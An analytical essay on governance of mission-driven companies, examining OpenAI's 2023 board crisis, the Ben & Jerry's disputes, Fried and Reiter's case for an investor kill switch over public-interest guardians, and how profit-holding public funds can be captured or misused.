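On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and director, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Concerns about safety and the speed of commercialisation reportedly contributed. Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which according to Fried and Reiter owned 49% of the for-profit company, learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement.

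OpenAI's managers and investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. On 19 November the board appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive, and Microsoft announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join it to lead a new AI team.

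The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. They included Ilya Sutskever, a director who had helped remove Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first named as interim chief executive. On 22 November the board gave in and reinstated Altman. Adam D'Angelo was the only director who stayed.

The board failed because the company's value depended on employees who could leave. Microsoft could offer them both jobs and computing power. Many employees also had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The directors could have held out only by accepting the company's ruin, and the same people could still have built the same models at Microsoft.

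The board also seems to have lacked information. The directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. Former directors testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Altman had misled them, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). The verdict was based on when Musk had sued, so it did not settle whether Altman had misled them. If he had, the board was relying for its facts on the person it was supposed to supervise.

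A board that tried to give away part of OpenAI's value over its managers' objections could face the same revolt. The board would have a better chance of succeeding if the company had promised the payment before employees received their shares, because they would then have joined on those terms.

### Fried and Reiter's case for a kill switch

Most critics expect guardians to do too little. Weiss quotes the law professor Roberto Tallarita, who argued in 2023 that directors whom investors cannot dismiss are less likely to follow investors' wishes, but asked whether they are more likely to choose what is best for society. Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may give in to founders, staff and investors, but think they may also do too much. A company can reward directors for raising profits, but it cannot easily measure or reward benefit to humanity. Guardians who choose their own members therefore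 have no financial incentive to do well, and no one else can replace them if they do badly.

Fried and Reiter say that both boards caused "double trouble" because they harmed or endangered investors and also achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Zinger went from licensee to owner. Altman stayed at OpenAI, while most of the directors who had dismissed him left. Murati and Sutskever later left to start competing companies.

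Fried and Reiter's remedy for overreach is a kill switch like Anthropic's. They expect the threat of removal will usually be enough to make guardians back off, and they predict that any company that appoints such guardians in future will include a kill switch. They acknowledge that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little.

They think this drawback is tolerable partly because investors would probably not use the kill switch if humanity were really in danger. That makes sense for a dangerous model, which could harm investors too, but not for a sharing commitment. Cancelling a $100 billion payment gives investors $100 billion whether the guardians have been wise or reckless, so investors have as much reason to use the switch against good guardians as against bad ones.

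A company could limit this problem by letting stockholders remove the guardians but not cancel the payment. A court or an outside charity would choose the new guardians, who would have the same duty to collect the money. Stockholders could still remove a guardian who was wrecking the company, but they would gain nothing by removing one for collecting the payment.

A precise promise also leaves guardians less room to overreach. In lecture slides on AI and corporate law, Gadinis (2026) argues that these structures give people committed to a mission more freedom to choose but "no direction". Guardians who must collect 10% of a company's profits have much less to interpret than guardians who must "benefit humanity", who can read almost anything into their mandate.

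### How much do three companies prove?

Two of the three companies Fried and Reiter examined had no kill switch, and both had a crisis. Even if each such company had only a 30% chance of a crisis, both would have one 9% of the time. Weiss, who studied OpenAI and Anthropic, likewise warns that two companies are too few to separate the effect of a company's structure from everything else about it.

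The longer a promise runs, the more crises its guardians are likely to face. Ben & Jerry's went about 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI went less than five after it took on investors, an average of roughly one crisis every 13 years. At that rate, which is little better than a guess, the guardians of a promise due in 2060 should expect two or three crises.

Successful guardians may also leave no public record. A guardian who privately talks a chief executive out of a bad idea won't appear in any study, while a failed boycott or dismissal makes international news. The 2008 plant closure became public only because Ben & Jerry's directors later sued, and theirs is the only account of it.

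The claim that guardians achieved the opposite of their aims depends on what would have happened if the directors had done nothing. Zinger had been selling the ice cream for more than 30 years and would presumably have continued. The directors' boycott failed and made his position harder to reverse, but it may not have increased his sales. They also obtained promises of $5 million for human rights groups and at least $20 million for Palestinian farmers, though they are still in court over some of the money.

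Altman would have stayed at OpenAI if the board had not dismissed him, but Murati and Sutskever might have left anyway. Anthropic's founders had left by 2021, well before the crisis over his dismissal, so OpenAI could lose safety-minded staff without a crisis.

The harm to investors is also uncertain. Fried and Reiter note that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the boycott announcement, but it also released disappointing results that month. OpenAI's investors came close to disaster but ended up much richer, since the company's valuation rose about tenfold between the crisis and March 2026. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

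These objections weaken the case that guardians generally do more harm than good, which Fried and Reiter don't quite claim. They leave the narrower and more convincing point that the guardians at both companies started a fight without controlling the staff or the money they needed to win it.

Evidence also suggests that guardians can be removed even without a kill switch. Magnum removed the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's by changing the bylaws, and OpenAI's employees forced out most of a board in five days. Fried and Reiter reply that Magnum's move may prove unlawful and came only after four years of damage. But the two cases suggest that a kill switch would add to the considerable pressure guardians already face.

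### When the public's body holds only profit rights

A fund without votes can't dismiss a chief executive or stop a company from selling its products, so it has little power to harm the company. But the people who run the fund can still misuse its money.

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which gives away money it receives from the company, paid $104,000 to the Oakland Institute, a nonprofit that Mittal ran while she was a trustee of the foundation. According to a press report cited by Fried and Reiter, a watchdog group complained to the tax authorities about the payment. A complaint doesn't prove wrongdoing, but a public fund could avoid the question by banning grants to organisations that its trustees run.

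Unilever cut off the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's money, about $5 million a year, in June 2025. It said the trustees had resisted basic oversight and not cooperated with its auditors. The cut came during the dispute over Gaza, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether Unilever was checking for misuse or punishing its critics. In August 2026, Ben & Jerry's signalled that it would replace the foundation.

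The foundation was vulnerable because it depended on donations, which the merger agreement had guaranteed for only ten years. A fund that owned shares would keep them after such a dispute. The fund should still accept audits, but from an auditor whom neither the company nor the fund's managers can dismiss.

If the fund owned shares, it would lose money whenever the share price fell, as the OpenAI Foundation does. Its trustees may therefore keep quiet about a dangerous product, or even about a founder who is breaking another promise to the public. Fried and Reiter add that the OpenAI Foundation's directors have more money to give to causes they favour when the company does well.

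A fund can reduce this conflict by selling. If it sells 10% of its remaining shares every year, it will own less than half its original shares after seven years. The company may object that large sales push down the share price, and politicians may object too. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey announced that it planned to sell its stake and diversify. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community, and the trustees dropped the plan. A 2008 study by the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, which Fried and Reiter cite, estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust had votes as well as profits, but a fund without votes could face the same pressure not to sell.

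A company can also influence a fund by being helpful. It might lend staff to the fund, give the fund's grantees free access to AI models, or suggest projects that also benefit the company, such as training workers to use its products. Each grant could sound charitable, so a useful check is whether the fund would still pay if the recipient chose a competitor's model.

State attorneys general could sue the trustees of such a fund, but Tallarita argues that attorneys general's offices are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits properly. A grant that merely favours the company would also be hard to challenge. Suppose captured trustees give away 5% of the fund's remaining shares each year, starting from $100 billion, and all of it is wasted. If a court removes them after four years, the public has lost about $18.5 billion at a constant share price, and the new trustees still have $81.5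 billion in shares.
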